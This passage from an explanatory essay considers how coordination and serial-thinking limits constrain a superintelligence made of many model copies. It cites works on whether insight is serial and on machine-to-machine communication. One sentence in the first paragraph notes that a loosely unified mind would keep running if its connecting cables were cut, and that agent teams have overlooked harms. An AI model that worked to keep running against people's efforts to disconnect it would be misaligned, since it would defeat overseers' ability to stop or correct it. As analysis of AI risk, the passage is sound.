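How much these limits constrain a superintelligence depends largely on how much unity a useful or dangerous ability requires. A thousand copies of a model could search software for security flaws with little communication, while trading on a stock exchange requires very fast decisions in one small place. Few tasks seem to require fast coordination over long distances, such as revising a plan a thousand times a second in response to events all over the Earth. Loose unity could also make a mind less safe without making it less capable. Teams of identical agents have overlooked harms that a single agent noticed, and a mind whose parts can work independently would keep running if someone cut the cables between them.

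People also disagree about how serial the important problems are. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that new insights come one after another, so extra agents don't help produce them. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* cites a similar claim by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who gives Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's work on algebraic geometry as examples. Einstein and Grothendieck each worked through long chains of thought, but a group of minds that could share half-formed ideas might have found shorter ones. If insight is serial, that mainly reduces the advantage of size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* accepts that a mind running 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of such thinking in a few days, and it could do so in one building.

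The least certain question is how far machine communication will surpass communication within human organizations. People on a team have to explain their ideas to each other in speech and writing, and so far most teams of AI agents have done much the same, often with poor results. If copies of a model could share internal states and learn continuously from each other's work, they might coordinate in numbers that no company could manage. Trammell's ceiling might then be too high to matter for a long time, although the agents would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.
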